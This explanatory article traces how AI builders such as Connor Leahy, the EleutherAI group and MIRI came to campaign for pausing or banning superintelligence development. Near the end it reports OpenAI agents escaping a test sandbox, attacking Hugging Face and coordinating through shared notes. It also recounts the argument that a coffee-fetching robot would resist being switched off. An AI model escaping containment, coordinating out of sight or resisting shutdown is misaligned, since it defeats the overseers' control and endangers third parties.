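# AI builders who became advocates for stopping frontier AI development

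## Who counts as a builder, and what it means to call for a stop

Some of the people who built large AI models, or did the science underlying them, now want the industry to stop building stronger ones. Connor Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that trained large language models and gave them away, and now works for a campaign against superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks helped make current systems possible, signed a call in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence. In 2026 several researchers resigned from the leading laboratories with public warnings, though most of their colleagues had much the same evidence and stayed.

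The quarrel is mostly about a kind of AI that does not exist yet, and about whether the methods behind present models lead there.

### What builders build

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that could come next. It uses a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers. The program assigns a probability to the word that actually follows in a passage and receives a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.3 and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7. An algorithm then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and the process repeats over an enormous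 quantity of text. Developers then train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. GPT-J, which EleutherAI released in June 2021, has six billion parameters and was already small beside the frontier models of its day. Much of the worry about AI models starts with the fact that programmers don't write these parameters, and nobody can yet tell from them what a model will do in an unfamiliar situation.

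Scaling means improving a model by using more parameters, data and computation rather than a new design. Developers found that a model's prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve as all three grow, so a company could plan a better model by budgeting for a bigger one, and this attracted investment. Scaling also gave would-be regulators something to count, because very large training runs need many specialised chips.

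Open release means publishing a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify it. A company that keeps the parameters on its own servers can correct or withdraw a model, but nobody can recall copies of published parameters, and a user with modest means can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. However, outside researchers need the parameters to examine a model's internal workings.

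Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to reliably pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Reliability is the hard part, because developers see how a system behaves in tests and have to infer how it will behave when it is more capable or in situations the tests didn't cover.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, describes superintelligence in its *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar. It means AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, though definitions vary enough that people can argue about whether a particular system qualifies.

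Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer who has worked on AI risk for more than twenty years, argues in his TIME essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) that alignment is a worse problem for a superintelligence than for a chatbot. Engineers normally learn from failure, he says, but a failure with a superhuman system would leave nobody alive to learn. His argument is strong if there will be one decisive first attempt. It is much weaker if systems improve by small steps and the early failures are survivable and informative. Many disputes between builders are about this point.

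### Builders and their neighbours

A builder is someone who trained, released or funded large neural networks, or made basic scientific contributions to them. Hinton and Bengio qualify for their scientific contributions, and Leahy for training and releasing models.

Someone who funds a particular training effort, paying for its chips and salaries, has helped make the model. Someone who buys shares in an AI company is an investor, and may know no more about neural networks than any other shareholder. Safety research, which includes alignment work and tests of how dangerous a finished model is, is a separate category, but it can overlap with building inside the laboratories. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, is alignment research that also improves a commercial product. A workable test is whether the person's work went into the model. Someone who only examines finished models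 is a safety researcher rather than a builder.

Campaigning requires no technical work, and one person can move between the roles. Leahy went from EleutherAI to Conjecture, an alignment research company he founded, and in 2026 to ControlAI, a campaigning nonprofit.

Influencing AI development does not by itself make someone a builder. Commenters on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* discuss an account in which Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, first encountered the idea of AGI in a 2000 talk by Yudkowsky, who later made the introduction to the investor Peter Thiel. If that account is right, Yudkowsky mattered to the history of frontier AI, but he did not train any AI systems.

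### From pacing to a permanent ban

"Stop" covers a range of demands, and a person who supports one may detest the next.

Pacing, the mildest proposal, means slowing frontier development by agreement without stopping it. Laboratories might, for example, agree on a testing period between model generations or a limit on how fast training computation may grow. The weakness of pacing is that each company has to trust its rivals to keep the same pace.

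A pause is a temporary stop to training above a stated capability. The best-known version is the open letter of March 2023, whose signatories asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought this was better than nothing but refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little. The field had taken more than sixty years to reach its present capabilities, he wrote, and making superhuman AI safe could easily take half that long, or about thirty years.

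Signatories of the Future of Life Institute statement call for a ban on developing superintelligence, with no fixed end date. The ban would stay in force until scientists broadly agree that the work will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public firmly supports going ahead. Both conditions must be met, and the statement names no one to judge whether they have been.

The ban is also narrower than a pause. In the release that accompanied it, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute praises AI tools that could help with pressing problems and objects to the race beyond them. The prohibition would therefore allow the next frontier model, which a pause would block, provided it were not superintelligent. No developer can say beforehand which training run would cross that line, so a regulator would have to ban something measurable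 that falls short of it, such as runs above a certain amount of computation. The prohibition would then start to look like a long pause.

Yudkowsky calls for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would track every advanced chip sold, cap the computation anyone may use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms become more efficient. "Indefinite" means only that no end date has been set, and his institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), does not want the halt to last forever. In a strategy update of January 2024, MIRI says it wants the halt to last until human understanding of these systems has changed drastically and governments can keep them out of reckless hands. In the same update, its chief executive says it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never built superintelligence.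 On a later page, MIRI asks for delay "for as long as necessary". These proposals are conditional bans, but their conditions are very hard to meet.

If governments will not go that far, MIRI's fallback is an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a project or the whole field if policymakers later decide to. Adopting it would not immediately stop any development.

A permanent ban has no conditions for lifting it. One reader argued for something like it in the comments under MIRI's update, proposing that people accept their biological limits and "rationally stagnate our technology". A commenter on *Deconfusing Pauses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the problem with this. Either scientific progress in general stops, or it continues and makes AGI steadily easier to build, in which case only constant surveillance of every person and computer could prevent it.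 The commenter regards both outcomes as catastrophes in themselves. MIRI's halt would face the same problem if its conditions for ending were never met, since its falling cap on computation would eventually reach ordinary machines.

People disagree about how long a halt should last and how far states should go to enforce it. Yudkowsky wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and to run some risk of nuclear war. Forum readers of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* split over this. One commenter, who put the chance of doom below 20%, thought the plan insane at that estimate but sensible for someone who puts it above 99%. Another replied to critics that Yudkowsky was only being frank about what it means to treat AGI like nuclear proliferation.

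People who agree about treaties, chips and airstrikes can still disagree about an enforced halt because they differ on *p*, the chance of catastrophe if development continues. Let *q* be the chance of catastrophe under the halt, and *c* the chance that enforcement itself causes something equally bad. Leaving aside whatever good the delayed AI would have done, the halt is worth it when *p* − *q* is greater than *c*. For example, if *p* is 0.99 and *q* is 0.3, the halt is worth it for any *c* below 0.69, but if *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.1, *c* must be below 0.1.

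### Four questions about a change of position

A builder who comes to support a stop may have revised *p* or something else. Four questions help distinguish the possibilities, and the answer to more than one can be yes.

Hinton is a clear example of a builder who changed his view of how dangerous AI is. He has said he now takes seriously the possibility of AI systems taking control.

MIRI's staff had feared superhuman AI for about two decades when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to MIRI's 2024 update, those models made some of them think it more plausible that world-destroying AGI needed few or no further algorithmic advances. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast for AGI was nine years away. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person said 52.

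MIRI was unusually explicit about changing its view of what could be done about the danger from AI. Its leaders had long put more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement, which they thought faced obvious difficulties. By 2023 they had lost much of their hope for alignment research, while politicians and the public had taken the warnings better than expected. So they moved their effort to policy, a shift that did not require a new opinion about the danger. One colleague, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote. She wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research, and she expected persuading decision-makers at AI labs to achieve more than regulation over the next one to three years.

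**Did only their public statements change?** Suppose a laboratory employee has privately put the risk of catastrophe at one in ten for years, and tells a newspaper so the week after resigning. This looks like a conversion to readers, but the employee's estimate hasn't changed. This question is often the hardest of the four to settle, because the main witness to a person's past private beliefs is that person. What they wrote at the time is better evidence than what they remember later.

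### A forerunner

Yudkowsky's case shows how useful such records are. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set out a project to create a self-improving AI by 2010, or preferably 2005, before nanotechnological war could wipe out humanity. He wanted its supporters to resist AI regulation and evade any that passed. In July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, with Brian and Sabine Atkins.

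MIRI says it first aimed to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality, and turned to alignment around 2003. But *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives its official purpose from 2000 to 2006 as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, and Yudkowsky (2001) was already describing how to design a benevolent AI in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) explains that he had noticed the alignment problem by 2001 but pressed on because failure did not seem real to him. In late 2002, he saw what his 1997 proposals would have done and concluded that he was not ready to build.

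Legg objected in the comments that making AGI safe would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so the careful group would probably lose the race. Yudkowsky answered that having rivals was no reason to go ahead without understanding the basic problems. He kept to research for more than another decade, until MIRI judged in 2020 that its latest research programme had largely failed. He called for a worldwide halt in March 2023.

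Yudkowsky set out to build a superintelligence but never trained a large model, so he is a forerunner of the builders who changed position rather than one of them. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* criticizes him for making a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at every stage of his career.

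## EleutherAI, 2019–2022: the case for building and releasing large models

Connor Leahy's first large language model was a copy of one that OpenAI had withheld. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. AI researchers normally published the models they trained, but OpenAI published only a small version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared people would use the full one for spam, fake news and fake accounts. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that academics who work on language mostly disliked the decision. They thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity.

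### A student copies GPT-2

Leahy was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning in his spare time. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he writes that Google lent him AI chips through a programme for researchers, and that the staff usually gave him more when he told them he was running short. He ended up with a machine he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's. Training took about a week. He spent about 200 hours on the whole project, mostly in April and May 2019, and €600 to €800. OpenAI had published neither its training code nor its data, so he collected text from pages that Reddit users had linked to and guessed the settings OpenAI had left out of its paper.

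He put the code online, along with a model slightly larger than the biggest one OpenAI had released. On 6 June he announced that he would publish the full-size model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. He defended the plan in an essay of about 11,000 words, arguing that a public release might push people to deal with the misinformation already on the internet. He asked readers to argue with him.

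Leahy talked for an hour with three OpenAI employees, Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu. He learned that OpenAI had debated the matter much more than its announcement suggested, but he still planned to publish the model. A conversation with Buck Shlegeris of MIRI then changed his mind, and on 13 June he announced in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that he would not release it.

He still stood by most of what he had written, and his new reason had little to do with GPT-2. He now thought that someone would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed shared safety norms before that happened. They had to be able to delay a release without ridicule or damage to their careers, even if their worries later proved wrong. He thought that overriding OpenAI's first attempt at such a delay would have set a bad precedent.

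The model, meanwhile, turned out to be poor. OpenAI helped Leahy measure it, and he published the scores in an *Addendum* (2019):

| Test | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB (newspaper text) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

These numbers are perplexities, where lower is better. Perplexity is *e* raised to the model's average penalty on the test text, which training is meant to reduce. Its inverse is a kind of average of the probabilities the model gave to the right answers. On LAMBADA, this average was about 12% for OpenAI's model and under 1% for Leahy's. Leahy admitted that he had let training and test data mix, and that the samples he had shown came from a version about halfway through training. He doubted that his model was as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had already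 published. But he thought its faults were easy to fix and that somebody could save computation by starting from it.

One commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, suspected that embarrassment and flattery explained Leahy's reversal better than argument did, since he gave up nothing by withholding a model that didn't work. Leahy wrote that the failure had instead tempted him to publish the model and apologise, because most of the safety worries had gone. He called the decision to withhold it "mostly symbolic", a signal of good faith. His account seems believable, but it also means that the episode is weak evidence of what he would have done with a working copy.

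OpenAI's caution delayed the publication of a full-size GPT-2 by some months. In its six-month review, OpenAI said that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but that nobody had yet published a full-size model. Two master's students with no language modelling experience then published one, explaining in *OpenGPT-2* that they wanted to show how easy it was. On 24 October 2019, CNAS wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* that it expected OpenAI to release its own full version any day.

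### From a joke to 20 billion parameters

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI sold access to it and gave Microsoft an exclusive licence. On a Discord server for machine learning hobbyists, Leahy half-jokingly suggested copying GPT-3, and another member took the idea seriously. In July 2020 Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao set up their own server, which EleutherAI counts as its founding. The group's name comes from the Greek word for liberty. Black led model training and Gao led the work on data.

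EleutherAI started with the Google chips that Leahy could still use from his GPT-2 project. In a July 2021 retrospective, the group admitted that nobody had expected to get very far, but they had nothing better to do during the pandemic.

OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, so the volunteers assembled their own. The Pile, which they announced on New Year's Day 2021, holds 825 GiB of text from 22 sources, including biomedical papers, court opinions, patents, computer code, film subtitles, Wikipedia, books and the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron. GPT-3, by contrast, had been trained on scraped web pages, books and Wikipedia. The volunteers built the Pile without funding and also gave it away.

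Finding hardware was harder. VentureBeat, a technology news site that interviewed the founders in early 2021, reported that Leahy's borrowed chips would have taken more than two years to train a model of GPT-3's size. CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that also rented out processors, offered its own machines without charge. In return, EleutherAI would publish the finished model and thank CoreWeave prominently. The founders hoped to have something like GPT-3 by August 2021, but then there was a worldwide chip shortage.

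They published these models, all of which they trained on the Pile:

| Model | Parameters | Release | Size relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion | 21 March 2021 | 1/135 and 1/65 |
| GPT-J-6B | 6 billion | June 2021 | 1/29 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | 9 February 2022 | about 1/9 |

The volunteers thought of the GPT-Neo models as practice, so they left them on hard drives for months and were then surprised by the public interest. GPT-J-6B performed about as well as the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, the closest to it in size.

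Black, Biderman, Leahy and colleagues (2022) describe EleutherAI's largest model in *GPT-NeoX-20B*. They trained it on 96 Nvidia processors and took many settings straight from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper because they couldn't afford to search for good ones. OpenAI had not trained a model of exactly that size, so they chose a learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) between those of two GPT-3 models. To their knowledge, GPT-NeoX-20B was then the largest model of its type that anyone could download. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) dates it to 21 months after GPT-3. EleutherAI never trained the 175-billion-parameter model it had set out to build.

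### What they thought about the danger

Leahy already took AI risk seriously. In December 2019 he published an essay with the subtitle "The looming future we would rather ignore". In July 2021, when his day job was at a company called Aleph Alpha, the host of The Jim Rutt Show introduced him in *Transcript of Currents 038* as a researcher whose greatest interests were alignment and strong AI. Speaking as EleutherAI's founder in the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, Leahy gave a standard argument from alignment research. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee will stop its owner from switching it off, even if it has no will to live, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off.

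The rest of the group talked in the same way. In its 2021 retrospective, EleutherAI called alignment one of the most important problems of our lifetime, if not the most important, and the core of its motivation for building large models. It also reprinted a member's joke comparing AI development to the Manhattan Project, but with a tiny fraction of the money, "random nobodies from the internet" doing the work, and the atmosphere expected to ignite. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, write that the group had focused on alignment and other AI risks since its inception, and that its research might contribute to catastrophic or even existential risks.

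Leahy didn't believe anyone could hold the technology back. He told VentureBeat that models would keep growing for as long as growth improved them, and that whoever had the biggest computer would have the best model. "I wish this wasn't so," he added, "but there isn't really anything that can be done about it." He now campaigns for governments to intervene, so his earlier belief that nothing could be done matters more to his change of position than any belief about whether AI is dangerous.

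### The argument for release

People kept asking EleutherAI why a group that feared AI was releasing large models. EleutherAI answered in *Why Release A Large Language Model?*, published by the time of the July 2021 retrospective. The post uses "we" for the group, refers to Leahy in the third person, and includes a warning that it does not cover everything the members believed. It is safest to treat it as a collective position, though Leahy had made much the same case to VentureBeat under his own name.

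EleutherAI was "by now quite certain" that building and releasing a model like GPT-3 was good for society on balance. Its argument had four premises.

Some important safety research needs access to large trained models, including their parameters, which companies selling only API access don't provide. Some abilities also appear only in larger models, such as getting better at a task after seeing a few worked examples. EleutherAI took very seriously the possibility that the first transformative AI would be a scaled-up version of existing models, without any new scientific idea. If so, researchers could study an early form of the dangerous technology by studying existing models.

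EleutherAI argued that models of GPT-3's size were not "world-endingly dangerous", since GPT-3 already existed and no malicious AI had taken over. In its view, people therefore had time to study such models before the truly dangerous ones arrived.

EleutherAI argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper. In its view, the paper showed that a simple, known design keeps improving as its makers spend more, so any well-funded organisation could then build a similar model. EleutherAI cited OpenAI's own estimate that its lead over imitators was six months at best, and listed companies and institutes that were already catching up. It reasoned that if volunteers with donated hardware could build such a model, just about anyone could. It also guessed that the most dangerous 1% of actors would cause more than 99% of the harm, and thought trying to keep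 the technology from them was futile.

The case for release was that secrecy did not provide security. Language models were another tool for deceiving people, like Photoshop, and nobody dealt with Photoshop by banning it. Troll farms and recommendation algorithms were already doing more harm. Companies that sold access to a model without releasing it could claim credit for safety while giving up almost nothing.

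EleutherAI stated one exception, a "truly unprecedentedly large model (say one quadrillion parameters)", which it would not release because nobody could know what such a system might be capable of.

### Which premises survive a larger model

A quadrillion parameters is about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3 and 50,000 times the size of the largest model EleutherAI trained. The group gave no rule for sizes in between. If the important word is "unprecedentedly", the rule is to publish only models of a size that somebody else has already run without disaster. That rule would have allowed everything EleutherAI released. It would also allow later groups to publish larger and larger models, each a little behind the frontier, because the limit would rise whenever a company built something bigger.

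Size is also a poor measure of what a model can do. EleutherAI discovered this by accident. In a later history, it recalls that its volunteers reached the end of the Pile while training GPT-NeoX-20B, started a second pass to see what would happen, and saw the model keep improving. A few months later, DeepMind published the general result that developers had been training models on too little text for their size. Two models with the same number of parameters can therefore differ a lot in ability, and a limit on parameters would not account for this.

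The claim about world-ending danger was true of the models it covered, but it gets weaker with every increase in scale because it rests on experience with models that people have already used. It was slightly hasty even for GPT-3. OpenAI could have withdrawn GPT-3 at any time, so a year without catastrophe doesn't fully test what happens after an open release.

The need for access, if anything, grows with scale, which complicates the argument for release. If the properties safety researchers most need to study appear only above some size, a published model has to be large enough to have them and small enough that publishing it does little harm. EleutherAI was betting that these ranges overlap because early versions of dangerous behaviour appear in models too weak to do much harm. The bet was reasonable in 2021, though nobody had shown that it was right. A critic could accept the value of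 access and still think that no model would be both useful for this research and safe to publish.

Alignment researchers did work with GPT-Neo and GPT-J. EleutherAI also offered partially trained versions of GPT-NeoX-20B to anyone who asked, so that people could study how abilities develop during training, but it reports that it received no serious requests. In December 2022 it released Pythia, a set of smaller models designed for studying this. Within a week, two papers had cited it and a dozen people had written in. Researchers may have needed well-organised models more than large ones, which would count slightly against the original plan to release large models.

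The 99% figure has no calculation behind it. It is plausible as a claim about rich companies, but EleutherAI's own experience weakens the claim that just about anyone could copy GPT-3. EleutherAI had free processors and some very capable volunteers, and it still took until February 2022 to produce a model about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Public models as large as GPT-3 did arrive in 2022, but they came from Meta and from BigScience, a large research collaboration, rather than from a group of people working in their spare time.

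The guess about the most dangerous 1% also depends on these actors having the money and skill to train a model themselves. Rich governments do, but people with bad intentions and little money gain the most from a free download. This may hardly have mattered for propaganda in 2021, since, as Leahy pointed out, hiring a troll farm was cheaper and easier. That reasoning would not apply to a model that could do something its users couldn't buy elsewhere.

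The slogan about secrecy comes from computer security, where engineers say that a lock should stay safe even if burglars know how it works. OpenAI had published GPT-3's design but withheld its parameters, which is more like withholding the key. The GPT-2 episode also counts against the idea that restraint is futile. More than five groups had copied the model by August 2019, yet none had published it at full size. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, had explicitly chosen to hold back a large one. The restraint lasted for months among people who could have broken it at any time, until two students ended it, which also illustrates EleutherAI's point. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost of training a model of that class from scratch at around $20 by then. A delay can give people time to prepare, but a model that is expensive to copy when new will become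 cheaper to copy.

### Did the releases speed anyone up?

Critics of EleutherAI worried mainly that it would bring AGI closer. In an online exchange after the GPT-NeoX-20B paper came out, one EleutherAI member summarised the group's reply, saying that its models were far behind the frontier and so contributed very little to AGI, and that there was a significant chance that alignment research could not carry over to AGI without access to large language models. The critic in the exchange agreed that open models help safety research, but said that researchers who don't care about alignment can benefit from access too.

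The point about the frontier is well supported for the models. By the time Black and colleagues described GPT-NeoX-20B, other developers had trained models of the same general type with more than 500 billion parameters, at least 25 times as many as it had.

An outside analyst who studied how nine models like GPT-3 came about has tried to estimate the size of this kind of effect. The estimates are guesses, given with 90% ranges. If OpenAI had published its code for training GPT-3, EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B about two months sooner (one to six months), saving roughly a seventh of the 14 months or so it spent on the code. Meta, which had more staff and experience, would have saved about two weeks on its own copy of GPT-3 (one to six weeks). Open code therefore helps small groups far more than large ones. The analyst was 90% confident that code published after a long delay, as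 EleutherAI's was, would bring forward the next models from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic by no more than a month. Those companies already had their own code and were short of processors and engineers, which EleutherAI could not supply.

The analyst thought that OpenAI's published training settings also saved EleutherAI about two weeks, and would have saved anyone copying GPT-3 about 8% of the computing cost, or about $440,000. This supports EleutherAI's view that OpenAI's paper did much of the damage, though the share was far below 99%.

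The release of the Pile, EleutherAI's text dataset, is harder to defend on the grounds that larger developers were already ahead, because some of them used it. AI21 Labs trained Jurassic-1, a larger model than any of EleutherAI's, on the Pile, as its researchers privately confirmed to Black and colleagues. Meta used part of the Pile for its copy of GPT-3, which may have saved it more than a week. That is a small saving, but if EleutherAI directly sped up anyone near the frontier, it probably did so with the Pile, and its argument for release covered only models.

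EleutherAI also drew attention to large models and brought people into alignment. An interviewer who had talked with Leahy for three hours tried to estimate the group's net effect, taking the harm done by the GPT-3 paper as one unit. He put the effect of publishing the Pile at between 0.1 and 0.4 units of harm, and that of GPT-J at between 0.4 units of harm and 0.2 of benefit. He allowed up to one unit of harm for models that others might later release with the same tools. He counted as benefits the machine learning researchers who became interested in alignment through EleutherAI, and the four of its five core members who had moved into alignment work. His total ranged from one unit of harm to about 3.3 units of benefit.

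He admitted that intervals don't add up like that. The more serious problem is that the benefits depend on what people would have done otherwise, and Leahy, for example, had worried about AI before EleutherAI existed. Shivanshu Purohit, an engineer who worked on GPT-NeoX-20B, is a clearer case. He wrote in the 2021 retrospective that EleutherAI had led him to focus on AI safety for the first time in his life. The harms are no more certain than the benefits, and nobody has measured either. Taken literally, EleutherAI's 99% claim leaves about 0.01 of a unit for everything that came after the GPT-3 paper, but the interviewer assigned at least ten times that to the Pile alone.

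Gao left to work on alignment at OpenAI. Leahy launched Conjecture in March 2022, a month after the release of GPT-NeoX-20B. EleutherAI's history says one reason he left was that volunteers won't do boring work unless they are paid. It adds, as a joke, that he wanted employees he could legally force to put up pictures of geese and to keep dangerous findings to themselves.

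## Connor Leahy, 2022–2026: from alignment company to campaign for a ban

Conjecture kept its research private unless somebody made a case for publishing it, the opposite of EleutherAI's practice. In a 2022 interview, Leahy said that work meant to make a model safer usually also makes it stronger. For example, a researcher trying to make a network easier to understand might stumble on a trick that makes it five times more efficient, and nobody can take the trick back once it is published. He compared secrecy to wearing a seat belt. He expected to publish most of Conjecture's work eventually, but only after someone had checked that it was safe.

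He also wanted staff to be able to ask for secrecy without damaging their careers. He had heard that safety researchers at DeepMind wanted to withhold the company's finding that developers were training models on too little text, but that colleagues working on capabilities had objected. In 2019 he had given much the same reason for withholding his copy of GPT-2, so the new policy was partly a return to an older view. Conjecture later said that many organisations had voiced support for its policy but none had publicly committed to a similar one.

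### Five years or a hundred

Leahy ran Conjecture on the assumption that AGI might be five years away. He said that even a 30% chance of this was enough to plan around, because a five-year timeline calls for work that nobody expecting AGI in 15 years would do.

Leahy thought alignment was solvable, and said that with a hundred years "we would totally solve this". He mainly doubted that anyone could do it in five, with almost nobody working on the problem and no safe way to test a solution on the AI it was meant for. He expected that the effort would fail and that he would die as a result, but he intended to enjoy the attempt.

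Leahy already feared extinction in 2022 and responded by hiring researchers, so that fear can't explain why he later campaigned for a ban. "If you need to roll high, roll many dice," he said of his plan to set up many small teams with different ideas. He found the people building AGI overwhelmingly reasonable, even where he thought they were badly wrong, and took it as a very good sign that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered his messages.

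Leahy made Conjecture a for-profit company because he thought profits would sustain it longer than donations and help it hire. At the time, it wanted to hire more people than it could pay. He argued that models like GPT-3 had made many useful products possible, so Conjecture could sell fairly dull business software without advancing the state of the art. Leahy (2024) wrote in *2 Years* that the company had grown from 7 people to 20, built its own language models and advised politicians. By then, its programme to train independent alignment researchers had ended, apparently without success.

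### Reading a network from the inside

Much of Conjecture's early hope rested on mechanistic interpretability, which studies a neural network's parameters and internal signals to work out the steps it takes to reach an answer. In 2022 Leahy said that researchers could learn a great deal by studying the structure inside neural networks, and that it was "completely wrong" to call them black boxes that nobody could read.

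Leahy did not expect anyone to understand a whole neural network, but he hoped to find constraints that would make the problem small enough to reason about. He compared this to farming, where nobody can predict what will grow in a wild meadow, but a farmer who removes the other plants and grows a single crop can estimate the harvest. His example of such a constraint was myopia, meaning that a system pursues only its immediate result. A myopic system has no reason to behave well now in order to get something later. If engineers could enforce myopia and prove that it held, they could rule out long-term deception without understanding the rest of the network. Leahy expected a solution of this kind but did not claim to have one.

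In March 2023, Leahy gave a talk at MIT, *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety*, which he posted online that August (Leahy, 2023). He argued, on technical and political grounds, that mechanistic interpretability research would by default probably do more harm than good.

The technical reason was that an AGI would do some of its thinking outside the model. It would keep learning after training, and it would store and process much of what it knew in its surroundings, for example by keeping notes and writing programs to do part of its work. A researcher who could read the model perfectly would still need to understand those notes and programs, as well as how the system reasoned about itself and changed. One reader objected that moving data in and out of a model is slow, so an AGI would find it more efficient to improve itself directly. Another participant strongly disagreed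 but granted that the whole argument might depend on this point.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which distributes AI models. Ashby (2026), who interviewed Leahy about the incident in *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming*, reported that the agents had left each other notes on a message board to share methods and coordinate. Nobody could have learned the whole plan by inspecting one copy of the model, which supports Leahy's point. But people can read notes far more easily than parameters, and METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, studied the agents' exchanges in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Thinking done outside the model may sometimes be easier to oversee, at least while it is in a language that people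 can read.

Leahy's political reason was that companies would use whatever they learned from interpretability to build stronger models, and had little incentive to resist those gains or submit to monitoring. He called the work of Chris Olah's team at Anthropic brilliant but extremely early science, and thought it was doing more to make Anthropic look safe than to reduce the danger.

He added that he held this opinion largely because developers did not coordinate and publishing among competitors had drawbacks. So he had not withdrawn his claim that researchers can read networks. If governments made companies pass inspections before training larger models, the same research might be valuable. The claim of net harm also depends on how much interpretability speeds up the development of stronger models, which *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety* does not estimate.

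Researchers who stayed with interpretability have also lowered their hopes. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that he had once hoped to reverse-engineer AI models completely but now regarded interpretability as one useful tool among many. He still expected it to help throughout the development of AGI. He shared some of Leahy's doubts about how much researchers could achieve, but did not accept that the work does harm.

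### Building something people could audit

Conjecture's other large bet was cognitive emulation, an attempt to build useful AI systems whose work people could follow and control. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* contrasts this with the "default" path, on which developers train a superintelligent model as a central brain, tune it for generality and power, and then release agents based on it with open access to tools. Conjecture wanted to train language models for specific, predictable tasks and use them sparingly, as parts of a larger program.

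An insurer automating its claims on the default path might give an agent the files, the passwords and an instruction to deal with everything. Under cognitive emulation, a small model might pick out the date and the amount, ordinary code would compare them with the customer's policy, and another small model would draft the letter. If the insurer paid out the wrong sum, an employee could find the mistake by checking the result of each step. No part of the system would be capable of much outside its own task.

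Even if cognitive emulation had worked perfectly, no other company would have had to use it. OpenAI and its rivals could have gone on training larger general models, and a customer might have preferred a general agent that needed less setup. A safe design protects the world from a dangerous one only if everybody who could build the dangerous one chooses the safe one or a government makes them.

Conjecture was also building what it called state-of-the-art language models as the basis for these systems. That is in tension with Leahy's 2022 plan to make products without pushing the state of the art, although the phrase may only have meant that the models were good for their size. Building them does not contradict his opposition to AGI, which does not rule out training modest models for narrow tasks.

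By December 2024 Leahy and his colleague Gabriel Alfour sounded pessimistic even in a product plan, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024). They predicted that on its current path the world would miss the benefits of AI, and that people were far more likely to "drown in terrible AI slop", undermine cybersecurity and blow themselves up.

### An accusation of lying

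Leahy had begun asking for a stop well before that. He signed the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and in May he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, he worried that it would not address systems more capable than humans. If people build such systems and don't control them, he said, "the future belongs to them, not us".

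In October 2023, Leahy and Gabriel Alfour criticized people who agreed with them about the danger. *Lying is Cowardice, Not Strategy* describes a line of reasoning they had repeatedly met among AI safety researchers, investors and politicians. These people think it would be great if AGI progress stopped, but that this is infeasible, and they worry that saying so would make others take their feasible proposals less seriously. So they advocate the feasible proposals and keep quiet about the rest, without ever stating an outright falsehood.

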